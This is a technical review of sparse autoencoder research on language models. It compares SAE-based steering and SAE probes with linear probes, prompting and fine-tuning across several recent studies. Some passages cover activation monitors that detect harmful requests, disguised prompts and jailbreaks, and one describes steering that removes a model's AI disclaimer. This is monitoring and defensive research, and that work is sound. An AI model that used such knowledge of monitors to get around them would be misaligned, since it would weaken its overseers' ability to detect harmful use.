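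A later study repeated the filtering with one protocol before and after. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three models and tested 100 labelled latents from each. They also introduced another selection rule, which measures how much a latent changes the model's confidence in its next token:

$$\Delta C = -\log p^{\max}_{\mathrm{steered}} + \log p^{\max}_{\mathrm{original}}$$

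If amplifying a latent raises the probability of the most likely token from 0.2 to 0.9, ΔC is about −1.5. The rule favours latents that cause a large change in either direction, whatever the token is.

| Study | Model and layer | Selection rule | Before | After | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arad and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B, 20 | Output score | 0.293 | 0.546 | 1.9 |
| Arad and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B, 31 | Output score | 0.387 | 0.470 | 1.2 |
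| Wang and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B, 12 | Output score | 0.133 | 0.233 | 1.8 |
| Wang and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B, 12 | Confidence change | 0.133 | 0.328 | 2.5 |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen-2.5-3B, 17 | Output score | 0.171 | 0.292 | 1.7 |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen-2.5-3B, 17 | Confidence change | 0.171 | 0.399 | 2.3 |
| Wang and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B, 20 | Output score | 0.142 | 0.255 | 1.8 |
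| Wang and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B, 20 | Confidence change | 0.142 | 0.289 | 2.0 |

The output score thus also worked when a second group tested it. The advantage of the newer rule is less certain. Wang and colleagues grouped latents by the size of the confidence change, steered with each group, and kept the best group for each SAE, so some of the gain may come from selecting groups by their steering results. Their abstract reports a 52.52% improvement over the output score, but this is the difference between the two methods' average gains over unfiltered steering, 128% for the newer rule and 75% for the output score. The direct improvements over the output-score results are 41%, 37% and 13%.

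A rule that ignores the concept can work this well only if many latents barely affect the output. Removing them helps, but even the highest score in the table is about half of prompting's original score of 1.075 on Gemma-2-9B.

### Labels from Stack Exchange tags

Filtering latents by their effect does not change their automatic labels. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen replaced those labels with ones people had chosen on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums whose users tag their posts by topic. They ran posts and comments from eleven forums, including cooking, law, physics and sports, through Gemma-2-9B and a Gemma Scope SAE with 131,000 latents.

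Each latent then serves as a simple classifier. It flags a post if it is active on more than a share $\tau$ of the tokens. To match latents to tags, Jørgensen and Hansen use a version of F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged posts that have the tag) and recall (the share of tagged posts that the latent flags):

$$F_1^{c} = \max_{\tau} \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + w\,FP + FN}, \qquad w = \frac{(1-\pi_0)\,\pi}{\pi_0\,(1-\pi)}$$

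$TP$ is the number of tagged posts that the latent flags, $FP$ is the number of untagged posts that it flags, and $FN$ is the number of tagged posts that it misses. $\pi$ is the tag's frequency, and $\pi_0$ is a reference frequency of 0.001. The weight $w$ puts common and rare tags on the same scale, as if each occurred with frequency $\pi_0$.

With these settings, false positives sharply lower the calibrated F1. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 posts have the tag "baseball", which makes $w$ about 10. A latent that flags 60 of them and 40 other posts has an ordinary F1 of 0.60 but a calibrated F1 of only 0.21. A more cautious latent that flags 40 of them and 4 others has a lower ordinary F1, 0.56, but a higher calibrated F1, 0.44. Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that this strictness helps because users often leave out tags for side topics. A post may mention Europe without having the tag "europe".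 A high threshold selects posts in which the topic is prominent.

Jørgensen and Hansen then discard tags with fewer than 50 posts, discard latents with an output score below 0.001, and keep the 50 best remaining pairs of latent and tag. They steer by clamping the latent, and choose the strength for each pair from 20 values. They tuned the pipeline on layer 32 and seven of the forums, which left layer 17 and four forums as a check.

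On several forums, the selected latents steered about as well as LoRA had in the original benchmark, where it scored about 0.6. A control with 100 random latents and their Neuronpedia labels gave roughly the same low results as AxBench. Prompting still scored higher overall, but the selected latents nearly matched it on the concept rating, so the remaining gap came mainly from fluency and relevance to the request. For example, clamping a "china" latent made the model describe Beijing when asked to recommend places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, for an overall score of 0. With an "alcohol" latent, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French but added a warning about drinking, and scored 1.5. Jørgensen and Hansen describe such steering as controlled damage, more useful for research than for products.

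Removing the output-score filter made only a modest difference, and SAEs with a higher L0 steered about as well as very sparse ones. Even without the output score, the selected latents did better than random ones when both kept their Neuronpedia labels, so the improvement did not come only from clearer wording. However, Jørgensen and Hansen could not get good steering with Llama-3.1-8B and its SAEs.

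Matching on activity had not helped AxBench's SAE-A variant, so it is surprising that it worked at all for Jørgensen and Hansen. SAE-A had to supply a latent for each of 500 concepts, while Jørgensen and Hansen could keep the 50 best matches and drop the rest. They also used a much larger SAE and text written by people. No experiment has separated the effects of these differences, but the freedom to drop concepts probably matters a great deal.

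### Steering strength and the choice of concepts

AxBench adjusted the steering strength to each latent, although Jørgensen and Hansen write that it used a single value for all of them. Wu and colleagues state that they selected the factor "independently for every concept", and they multiplied it by the latent's own maximum activation. Jørgensen and Hansen also chose a strength for each pair, but they had more data for the choice, with 15 instructions in each split compared with five, so AxBench may have missed the best strength for some latents. The same would be true of the other methods whose strength it tuned.

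The choice of concepts is a more serious problem for the comparison with LoRA. Prompting also scored higher on the Stack Exchange labels than on the Neuronpedia ones, which suggests that the new concepts are easier to follow. Jørgensen and Hansen did not run LoRA on the new concepts. They used its old score, which came from 500 sampled concepts and different layers, and later training recipes raised LoRA's score considerably on Gemma-2-2B. The claim of near-parity thus compares the SAE on its 50 best-matched concepts with a weak version of LoRA on apparently harder ones. The comparison with prompting is much fairer because it uses the same labels and instructions, and the SAE scores lower than prompting.

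Keeping only the best 50 pairs is a reasonable way to show that an SAE contains directions whose effects match labels people chose independently, which AxBench's low average had put in doubt. But someone who starts with a particular concept needs to know how likely the SAE is to have a usable latent for it. The best 50 pairs don't show this, and neither does AxBench, because its concepts come from the SAE's own dictionary.

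### What the SAE adds when labels are available

Choosing latents by tags also loses much of the SAE's advantage of not needing labels. The pipeline needs at least 50 tagged posts for each concept, not far from the 72 positive examples that AxBench gave its supervised methods. The remaining advantage is scale, since one pass over a forum tests every latent against every tag. The output score needs no labels, but it can only rule latents out, not find one for a given concept.

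A fair test would therefore give SAE selection and simpler methods the same labelled examples. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026) reports such a test on three tasks: handling conflicting knowledge, changing sentiment and reducing toxic language. It compares four ways of ranking latents by how differently they behave on positive and negative examples. All four combine many latents into one steering vector. The table shows the percentage of successful outputs, with a range for the four SAE methods. The last column gives the results with neighbouring latents added.

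| Model and task | Difference-in-means | Linear probe | SAE selection | SAE selection with neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, knowledge conflicts | 63.6 | 65.4 | 68.5–70.0 | 68.6–71.3 |
| Llama-2-7B, sentiment | 45.0 | 47.6 | 45.1–65.6 | 47.3–66.9 |
| Llama-2-7B, toxicity | 67.9 | 71.4 | 72.3–80.8 | 74.5–85.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, knowledge conflicts | 60.3 | 42.4 | 58.5–59.8 | 59.5–60.1 |
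| Gemma-2-2B, sentiment | 42.5 | 44.8 | 44.4–50.0 | 46.4–50.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B, toxicity | 70.8 | 63.5 | 71.3–73.8 | 73.3–75.5 |

All four SAE methods beat difference-in-means in five of the six rows, sometimes by a wide margin. This is better evidence for SAE steering than the comparison with LoRA's old score, because every method had the same examples. But the table has no prompting or fine-tuning baseline, so it does not test AxBench's main ranking. The steering vectors are also hard to interpret. The top five latents under one selection rule for reducing toxicity include one labeled as strong frustration or anger, but also one about medical test results.

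Results on images are less favourable to the SAE. In *Beyond Interpretability*, Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025) steered CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, using labelled images similar to the one being classified. On a dataset with 100 categories, accuracy rose from 61.1% to 81.95% with SAE latents and to 81.85% with ordinary activations. Accuracy was 2.4 points higher with the latents on a bird dataset, and 7.1 points higher with ordinary activations on a third dataset. When CLIP's own guesses replaced the true labels, accuracy on the first dataset still rose to about 77% with either method, so most of the gain there required neither the SAE nor true labels.

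### Neighbouring latents and geometry

The neighbours in the last column of the table are meant to help when one concept is split across several latents. A ranking can put one of these latents near the top and miss the others. Liu, Wang and Zou therefore start with high-ranked latents and add those with the most similar decoder directions, even if these rank lower. They weight each neighbour by its cosine similarity to the original latents. Most gains are around one percentage point, and the largest is 4.5. Similarity seems to matter, since using random latents from the same pool instead of neighbours lowered success on the toxicity task by 2 to 6 points.

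A latent's neighbours affect steering even when they aren't selected. If two decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.4, adding 5 units of one also adds about 2 units along the other. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) tested whether this makes latents in crowded regions easier to steer. For each latent, they found the smallest strength that raised the model's refusal rate by ten percentage points on 100 safety-related prompts. They compared this strength with the average cosine similarity between the latent and its 50 nearest neighbours, which requires only the decoder weights to calculate.

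Latents in crowded regions needed less steering strength. The rank correlation between crowding and required strength was −0.55 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and −0.29 at the same layer of Gemma-2-2B. It was weaker in Llama-3.1-8B, and in Qwen3-8B it disappeared among the latents that could reach the threshold. Even where the correlation was strong, crowding ranked the latents only roughly and could not predict the strength each one needed. It could help someone decide which latents to try first, but they would still have to test them.

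Khan and colleagues found that the neighbours of easily steered latents were about 3.4 times more aligned with refusal than the neighbours of latents that were difficult to steer. An easily steered latent may therefore work because it moves many related directions at once. This is useful for increasing refusals, but it could make steering with a single readable latent less suitable for precise changes. Khan and colleagues did not measure side effects. They studied only refusal, and their keyword detector missed over 40% of refusals.

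### Readability and steering

SAE steering is appealing partly because a person can read what a latent stands for and know what it will do. Wang and colleagues tested whether SAEs with more readable latents also steer better. They ranked their 90 SAEs by average auto-interpretability score and by average steering score, then compared the rankings using Kendall's tau. Ignoring ties, tau is the share of pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders. It was 0.30, so about 65% of pairs were in the same order, compared with 50% expected by chance.

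The relation between readability and steering was strongest in the sparsest SAEs, with a tau of 0.54 at an L0 of about 50, and slightly negative at an L0 of about 520 or 820. When Wang and colleagues selected latents by their confidence change, the overall tau fell to 0.08, statistically indistinguishable from zero. They conclude that readability is at best irrelevant for the most effective steering latents. But they compared averages for whole SAEs, so their data support only the narrower claim that an SAE's general readability does not predict how well its best latents steer. Within one SAE, a readable latent could still steer better than an unreadable one.

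Jørgensen and Hansen's finding that sparsity matters little is compatible with the results of Wang and colleagues, though Jørgensen and Hansen present it as a contrast. Wang and colleagues found that sparsity affects how closely readability and steering are related, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen compared how well selected latents steer at different levels of sparsity. Wang and colleagues also found little relation between readability and steering after selecting latents.

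Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, built an AI agent that writes one description of what activates a latent and another of what the latent promotes in the output. Among latents with reliable descriptions of both kinds, the two descriptions had different meanings for 70.7%. The meanings can still be related, as in the paper's illustration of a latent that is active on words about cats and promotes "cute" and "lovely". If AxBench used such a latent to steer toward cats, it would record a failure even though the latent has a clear effect. Choosing latents using the agent's descriptions gave better steering on AxBench than filtering them by output score.

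Even a description of a latent's effect on the output may hold only at some steering strengths. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) examined a Gemma-2-2B latent labelled as relating to AI disclaimers, such as a model's statement that it is only a program. At one negative strength, the model replaced the disclaimer with a coherent voice that spoke as "we". In Qwen3-1.7B, steering a similar latent sometimes produced the voice of a contemplative philosopher. A search through 50 Qwen latents found no other coherent change of this kind, but the text had usually degraded before one could appear. Common checks for repeated phrases and abnormal length missed much of this damage, including in some settings where the variety of words had fallen to a third of its normal level.

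## Sparse autoencoder probes against linear probes on 113 datasets

SAEs have a better chance at detection than at steering, but AxBench's detection test was too easy, since simple word counts did almost as well as the best method. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, ICML 2025) reports a much broader comparison of SAE probes with ordinary classifiers, on 113 datasets. The comparison included conditions chosen because SAEs seemed likely to win there, but on average SAE probes gave no meaningful advantage in any of them.

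### Why an SAE might help a classifier

With plenty of clean data, an ordinary probe should win, since the SAE replaces Gemma-2-9B's roughly 3,500 activations per token with a hundred or so active latents and loses some information. The hope was that this loss would matter less than the advantage of starting from meaningful units when the training data are poor in one of four ways:

- **Scarce data.** With 20 examples and 3,500 coordinates, many different linear classifiers fit the training data perfectly, and most of them fail on new text. A few relevant latents leave fewer ways to go wrong.
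- **Unbalanced classes.** If only 5% of the examples are positive, the classifier has the same problem with the rare class even when the dataset is large.
- **Wrong labels.** A flexible classifier can fit the errors. One that has only a latent for ungrammatical text to work with cannot, because the errors do not follow that latent.
- **Shifted data.** A latent that stands for a concept should stay active when the style of the text changes, whereas an ordinary probe may have learned an accidental property of the training examples.

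All four arguments assume that the SAE has one or a few latents for the concept. If it does not, the classifier has to approximate the concept from latents for other concepts.

### Datasets, latents and classifiers

Each dataset is built around a yes-or-no question about a piece of text. The questions range from easy ones, such as whether the text contains the phrase "living room", to hard ones, such as whether a headline ran on a newspaper's front page or whether one sentence follows logically from another. Kantamneni and colleagues took the activations on the last token of each text at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, the layer where the ordinary classifiers did best on average.

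For the SAE probe, they computed every latent's activation on these tokens and ranked the latents by how differently they behave on the two classes:

$$\Delta_i = \left|\frac{1}{|T_1|}\sum_{j\in T_1} f_i(\mathbf{x}_j) - \frac{1}{|T_0|}\sum_{j\in T_0} f_i(\mathbf{x}_j)\right|$$

$T_1$ is the set of positive training examples and $T_0$ the set of negative ones. The probe is a logistic regression on the $k$ latents with the largest $\Delta_i$, trained with a penalty that pushes many of its weights to zero. The ranking is crude because it ignores how much a latent varies within each class. A latent that averages 10 on positives and 8 on negatives ranks above one that is always 1 on positives and 0 on negatives, although the second separates the classes perfectly. With $k$ = 128, both would probably be selected, but with $k$ = 16, the second could be left out.

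The SAEs came from Gemma Scope and had about 16,000, 131,000 or a million latents. In preliminary tests, less sparse SAEs made better probes and the number of latents hardly mattered, so the group used the version with the highest L0 for each size. They made this choice using test scores, which slightly favours the SAEs.

The SAE probes competed with five classifiers trained on the raw activations:

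- Logistic regression, which is the ordinary linear probe.
- PCA regression, which first reduces the activations to the directions along which they vary most.
- Nearest neighbours, which labels a text by the most similar training examples.
- XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones.
- A multilayer perceptron, a neural network with one to three small hidden layers.

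The group tried ten settings for each of the five baseline methods. The linear probe most often performed best, so most comparisons use a simple baseline.

### The quiver-of-arrows test

With several SAE probes and 113 datasets, an SAE probe will sometimes get the top test score by luck. That is of no use to someone who has to pick a classifier before seeing the test data. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore asked how much a person would gain from having SAE probes among the available methods, which they compared to arrows in a quiver. The person trains every method, picks the one with the best AUROC on validation data held back from training, and uses it on the test data. If $B$ is the set of baselines and $S$ the set of SAE probes, the gain is

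$$G = \mathrm{AUROC}_{\mathrm{test}}\big(m^*_{B\cup S}\big) - \mathrm{AUROC}_{\mathrm{test}}\big(m^*_{B}\big), \qquad m^*_P = \arg\max_{m\in P}\mathrm{AUROC}_{\mathrm{val}}(m)$$

The gain can be negative. Suppose these are the scores on one dataset:

| Method | Validation AUROC | Test AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| SAE probe | 0.91 | 0.87 |

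Adding the SAE probe to the options lowers the person's test score from 0.89 to 0.87, because the person picks it instead of logistic regression. Such errors are common when methods perform similarly, because a training set of 1,024 examples leaves only about 205 for validation. If the group had taken the best test score from each set of methods, adding SAE probes could never have lowered the result.

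Adding several SAE probes at once also puts them at a disadvantage, as the group acknowledges, because each one is another chance to pick a method that did well on the validation data by luck. But the best SAE probe also had a lower average test AUROC than logistic regression when the group compared the two directly, so this disadvantage does not explain the negative result.

### Results in each condition

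| Condition | What varied | Comparison | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing; up to 1,024 examples | Quiver | Best validation score on 14 of 113 tasks; slight average loss |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Quiver | No average gain at any size |
| Unbalanced classes | 5% to 95% positive | Quiver | No average gain at any ratio |
| Wrong labels | 0% to 50% of labels flipped | One SAE probe against logistic regression | No average gain at any noise level |
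| Shifted data | Eight datasets with altered test texts | One SAE probe against logistic regression | Often worse |

The last two conditions use a direct comparison because the validation data would have been misleading, either because they were mislabelled or because they differed from the test texts. The group repeated all but the shifted-data test on Llama-3.1-8B and again found no improvement on average, although SAE probes did better there on a few datasets.

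The scarce-data result depends partly on how the test handles ties. With very few examples, most methods get a perfect validation score, and Kantamneni and colleagues broke ties in favour of the SAE probe. At those sizes, the quiver is therefore close to a direct comparison between an SAE probe and a baseline. The lack of an average difference suggests that the SAE probe is about as good as the baseline rather than worse.

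The project's first report was much more favourable to SAE probes. In a 2024 post originally subtitled "Absolutely something!", Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels reported tests on over 60 datasets, in which SAE probes beat the best baseline in 27% of cases, and in 35% with fewer than 34 training examples. When many of the labels were wrong, SAE probes won on more than 60% of the datasets. They later added a note to the post that their results had become substantially more negative.

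In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* (2025), Kantamneni and Engels write that promising results initially "tricked" them several times, and that the SAE probes' advantage disappeared whenever they worked harder on the baseline. On some very noisy datasets, for example, SAE probes had the best test scores, but validation scores could not reliably identify those datasets in advance, so the wins were probably due to chance. They had also believed that only SAE probes could expose accidental patterns in a dataset, but an ordinary probe later revealed the same ones.

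The case against SAEs is less settled when labels are wrong. The early post used an SAE with a million latents and kept 100 of them, while the later paper used one with 16,000 latents, kept 128 and applied a different penalty. Any of these changes could have contributed to the reversal. The SAE probe also still scored higher on many individual datasets in the later paper, which the average doesn't show.

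### The "living room" latent

The shifted-data test changed the texts in three ways. Three datasets had their test texts translated into another language. In the dataset on the phrase "living room", for example, the training texts were in English and the test texts were in French. Another three had altered names or cartoon characters in place of historical figures, and two used deliberately difficult versions of standard grammar and logic tests.

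One latent, which an automatic description links to mentions of living rooms, recognised the phrase almost perfectly in English, with an AUROC of 0.99, but scored 0.64 on the French texts. Kantamneni and colleagues then had GPT-4o translate the phrase into 15 languages. The latent was most active on the English version and did not respond to the French one at all. Its description was accurate for English but did not mention this limit.

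A second possible explanation was that the probe relied on irrelevant latents. To test this, the group had one language model describe the probe's eight main latents and another rank them by relevance, then removed the low-ranked ones. Keeping only the top latent raised the score on the French texts by 0.024, far less than the drop from English to French. The lowest-ranked latent, described as relating to laboratory equipment, scored 0.648 in French, slightly more than the living-room latent.

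Kantamneni and Engels had seen the same failure with "control group", where a latent that was perfect in English stayed inactive in Spanish, German and French. They attributed this to the mostly English text used to train the Gemma Scope SAEs. But the Golden Gate Bridge latent in Claude 3 Sonnet was active in several languages, so latents are not generally tied to one language. The failure may be specific to these SAEs, which weakens the broader conclusion that SAE probes do poorly on unfamiliar data. But the SAE probe also did poorly at recognising politicians and at judging whether a sentence answers a question.

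### Pooling over tokens

The result conflicted with an earlier one from Anthropic. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (October 2024), Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained classifiers on SAE latents and on raw activations to separate harmful from harmless requests about biological weapons. On artificially generated test data, the SAE classifiers did as well as those using raw activations or slightly better. Their largest advantage was on requests translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or encoded as base64 (a way of writing data as letters and digits), where they reached an AUROC of 0.96, against 0.90 for raw activations. On requests written by people, raw activations did slightly better. The team described the work as preliminary and called raw activations a strong baseline.

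One difference is that the Anthropic team had trained its SAE on extra biology text. Another is that its classifier used the whole request. For each latent, the team took the highest activation on any token:

$$m_i = \max_t f_i(\mathbf{x}_t)$$

Suppose a latent for dangerous pathogens has activations of 0, 4 and 0 on three tokens. Max-pooling gives 4, whereas a last-token probe gets 0 and depends on the model having carried the information forward. Max-pooling suits latents because they are zero on most tokens, so a high maximum means something specific appeared. A coordinate of the raw activations is rarely zero and usually has no meaning by itself, so its maximum is mostly noise. Bricken's team also max-pooled the raw activations, which Kantamneni and colleagues consider too weak a baseline.

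They tried max-pooling on a random sample of their own datasets. Without pooling, SAE probes had beaten the baselines on 2.2% of the datasets. With pooled latents against last-token baselines, that rose to 19.6%. But the pooled SAE probe now had access to every token and its rivals only to one, so the group built a baseline that could also use the whole text. It learns two directions, $\mathbf{q}$ to decide which tokens matter and $\mathbf{v}$ to classify them:

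$$s = \sum_t a_t\,(\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{x}_t), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{x}_t}}{\sum_u e^{\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{x}_u}}$$

Suppose three tokens have values of 0, 3 and 0 for $\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{x}_t$ and −1, 2 and −1 for $\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{x}_t$. The middle token gets a weight of about 0.91 and the other two about 0.045 each, so the score is about 1.73. Averaging $\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{x}_t$ over the tokens would give 0, and using only the last token would give −1. The probe is called attention-pooled because transformers use the same kind of weighting in their attention layers. Bricken's team had suggested that such pooling could improve both kinds of classifier.

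When this baseline was included and validation data was used to choose between pooled and last-token versions for both SAE and baseline probes, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%. The paper describes the sample as 60 datasets, but all three percentages fit one, nine and four wins out of 46. With either sample size, the fall from 19.6% to 8.7% depends on only five to seven datasets. The exact size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but a win rate under 10% is far from a general advantage for SAEs.

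### Would a better SAE win?

Kantamneni and colleagues also tested whether newer SAE designs do better than early ones. They compared eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, from the original ReLU version to Matryoshka SAEs, all with about 16,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B. Scores rose slightly with publication date, but the trend was not statistically significant. Researchers now use the 113 datasets to test new designs. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) introduces one that outperforms earlier SAEs on the probing tasks of SAEBench, a collection of SAE tests, but only marginally on the 113 datasets.

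A commenter on the *Takeaways* post argued that even a perfect SAE might lose to an ordinary probe. The model may not represent every concept at layer 20, or may have no direction at any layer for something as complicated as logical entailment. An ordinary probe can still combine thousands of weakly related coordinates, whereas the SAE probe can use at most 128 latents. Someone replied that the fixed layer might favour ordinary probes, but probably made little difference, and agreed that the results matter little to anyone who only wants to use SAEs to discover unknown features.

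The paper's own data partly support the objection, since scores on almost all datasets kept rising as $k$ increased. But a test with known features suggests that flaws in the SAEs also lower their scores. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) generates artificial activations from a fixed list of features, so a perfect SAE would have one latent for each. Linear probes trained to recognise these features reached an average F1 of 0.974, while the best SAE reached about 0.88. Every concept in this test has its own direction, so the SAE's lower score cannot be due to concepts that the activations do not represent.

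Part of the loss may come from the encoder, which has to find the right latents in a single step. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) replaces it with a slower search for the best sparse combination on each activation. On the sparse-probing task from Kantamneni's team, SAE latents and raw activations both scored 92.21, and the search scored 92.38. On each of eight datasets with Gemma-2-2B, the search beat an ordinary TopK SAE, by an average of 1.2 percentage points, but it beat a raw-activation probe by an average of only 0.2 points. Better encoding can evidently recover much of what an SAE loses, but it gives the SAE little advantage over raw activations.

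### Studies that favour SAE probes

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) reached a positive conclusion in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, which came out in the same month as the first version of the 113-dataset paper. They used Gemma Scope SAEs to detect toxic language, harmful prompts and jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. They added up each latent's activations over all tokens and recorded only whether the total exceeded 1, rather than selecting a few latents. In a toxicity test covering five languages, their classifier had an F1 between 0.85 and 0.90, compared with 0.80 to 0.85 for a probe on the raw activations and 0.75 to 0.80 for a small set of latents chosen by mean difference.

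Kantamneni and colleagues point out that the raw-activation probe used only the last token. They also tried reducing pooled latents to zeros and ones, which made their SAE probes worse. But they pooled by taking each latent's maximum instead of its sum, which can give a different result. A latent with an activation of 0.4 on five tokens has a sum of 2, which passes the threshold, but a maximum of 0.4, which does not. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, lists further differences in the latents, classifiers and baselines, and concludes that pooling alone cannot explain the disagreement. The positive result is also less consistent than one would expect from its headline numbers. In tests that included transfer between languages, the small selections of latents had a higher average F1 than the full set, which scored higher only when comparing best results.

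*Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025), from OpenAI, tested probes on GPT-4o using an SAE with about 512,000 latents. The tasks were detecting harassment, violence and wrong answers to factual questions, and classifying film reviews as positive or negative. Probes on max-pooled latents mostly beat last-token probes on raw activations. The exception was film reviews with little training data, probably because the last token already carries most of the sentiment. Max-pooling the raw activations made the probes on them worse. About 1,000 latents worked best, many more than the 128 in the larger study, but performance was not very sensitive to the number.

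Tillman and Mossing did not test an attention-pooled probe, the baseline that removed most of the SAE advantage elsewhere. They did find another strong baseline, which they call prompted probing. It adds a question to the text, such as whether the passage contains violence, and applies a linear probe to the activations on the last token of the new prompt. The question leads the model to gather the relevant information at that token. Prompted probing needed the least training data, and SAE probes caught up only when examples were plentiful. On shifted data, SAE probes did worse than last-token probes in two of four tests, while prompted probes did at least as well in all four. However, prompted probing requires the model to process extra text for each check.

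The best evidence that SAE probes have an advantage under shifted data comes from a commercial application. *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes how Goodfire, an interpretability company, helped Rakuten, a Japanese technology firm, find names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in users' messages. The real messages were private, so the training data were artificial. The probes ran on Llama-3.1-8B and labelled each token separately. On real messages, SAE probes found more of the personal information than ordinary probes or extensively tuned attention probes. They also did better when some training labels were wrong, the condition in which Kantamneni and Engels's early results had been most favourable. Rakuten put the SAE probes into use.

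Goodfire suggests several reasons for the difference from the 113-dataset study, including the larger shift between training and real data, the smaller SAE and the labelling of single tokens. The SAE's training data, including its language, may matter as well. Goodfire trained its SAE on English and Japanese, the languages of the messages, and the SAE probe had no advantage in an English-only test. Anthropic's SAE, which also did well on shifted data, was trained on extra biology text. The "living room" latent came from an SAE trained mostly on English and failed on French text. No experiment has varied only the SAE's training data across these tasks, so this explanation remains a guess, but it would be fairly easy to test.

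Even at Rakuten, a fine-tuned version of DeBERTa, a much smaller language model, matched the SAE probe at finding the exact boundaries of each piece of personal information and beat it when partial matches counted. Goodfire argues for probes mainly on cost and flexibility, but ordinary linear probes have the same advantages. New probes of either kind can share the same run of the model and do not affect the detectors already in place.

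## Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests and its change of priorities

Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested SAE probes on recognising harmful requests to a chatbot. In *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* (March 2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported that further training the SAE on chat data closed about half the gap between SAE probes and an ordinary linear probe. The team gave basic SAE research a lower priority because of the remaining gap and negative results from other studies.

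### The task

The team wanted a task that people outside interpretability cared about and in which SAEs seemed likely to have an advantage. They chose to detect harmful intent, meaning that the user asks for something harmful, and to test the detectors on kinds of prompt that were absent from the training data. The label depends only on the request, so a harmful request is a positive example even if the user disguises it well enough that the model complies.

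The training data combined harmful requests from HarmBench, a public safety benchmark, with ordinary instructions from the Alpaca collection. For the out-of-distribution test, the team used a different set of harmful requests, some internal chat data, and harmless prompts that sound toxic and that models often refuse by mistake. The team disguised some of the harmful requests. It also altered some prompts to keep the alarming words but make the request innocent, for instance by asking only for a text's word count. The out-of-distribution test used different disguises and alterations from the training data, and the weaker disguises mostly went into training. There were 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples and 3,850 out-of-distribution examples.

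All the classifiers used layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They took either each input's highest value in the prompt or its value on the token that ends the user's turn. The highest value worked only slightly better. Anthropic's earlier test on biology requests had shown a larger benefit, and Smith and colleagues suspect that in their own task the model already gathers the relevant information at the closing token.

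### Results

The linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and about 0.999 out of distribution.

Single latents did much worse than the linear probe and could not fit the training set, although the best one came close to the linear probe in some cases after the SAEs were trained further on chat data. Probes on about 20 latents fitted the training data and did almost perfectly on new prompts of the same kind, but did worse than the linear probe out of distribution, where the team had expected them to do better. The size of this gap is a little unclear. Smith and colleagues call the drop distinct in their summary, but in the detailed results they write that five latents largely closed the gap and that only a small gap generally remained.

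The linear probe scored 0.999, so an SAE probe could have beaten it by at most 0.001. The case for SAEs was based on the assumption that an ordinary probe would fail on new prompts, but this one did not. The team had also used SAE latents to find and remove accidental differences between the datasets, which probably helped the linear probe. The SAE probes could still have matched the linear probe, but they scored lower.

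### Further training on chat data

The team had trained the original Gemma Scope SAEs for the chat model on ordinary text laid out as user prompts. Those SAEs had never processed the chat model's replies, so they might have missed concepts that matter mainly in conversation. The team tried training new SAEs entirely on chat data and continuing to train the existing ones on it. Both methods improved the probes by about the same amount, so the team recommends the second, which takes less compute.

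Several variations made no clear difference. In one, the team reset some of the latents before the extra training, in case the existing ones all represented other concepts already. In another, they added the prompts used to train the probes to the SAE's training data. This should have helped if SAEs failed mainly because they had seen too little relevant text. But the measurements were noisy, and the team thought a larger set of prompts might reveal differences. Resetting latents made the SAE less readable on average than the original, even though its probes were better.

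### Information lost in the reconstruction

To separate the effect of imperfect reconstruction from that of using few latents, the team trained linear probes on the SAE's full reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$. For a probe with weights $\mathbf{w}$ on the original activations,

$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{w}\cdot\hat{\mathbf{x}} + \mathbf{w}\cdot(\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}})$$

A probe on the reconstruction cannot use the last term. The table shows how much worse it performed than a probe on the original activations.

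| SAE | Training prompts | New prompts of the same kind | Out-of-distribution prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma Scope | 0.00087 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| After further training on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

If these are differences in AUROC, the probes on reconstructions scored about 0.95 and 0.96 out of distribution. The reconstruction evidently keeps nearly all the information needed to classify familiar prompts. Those prompts probably contain several clues to harmful intent, so losing one has little effect on the score, but fewer of the clues carry over to unfamiliar prompts.

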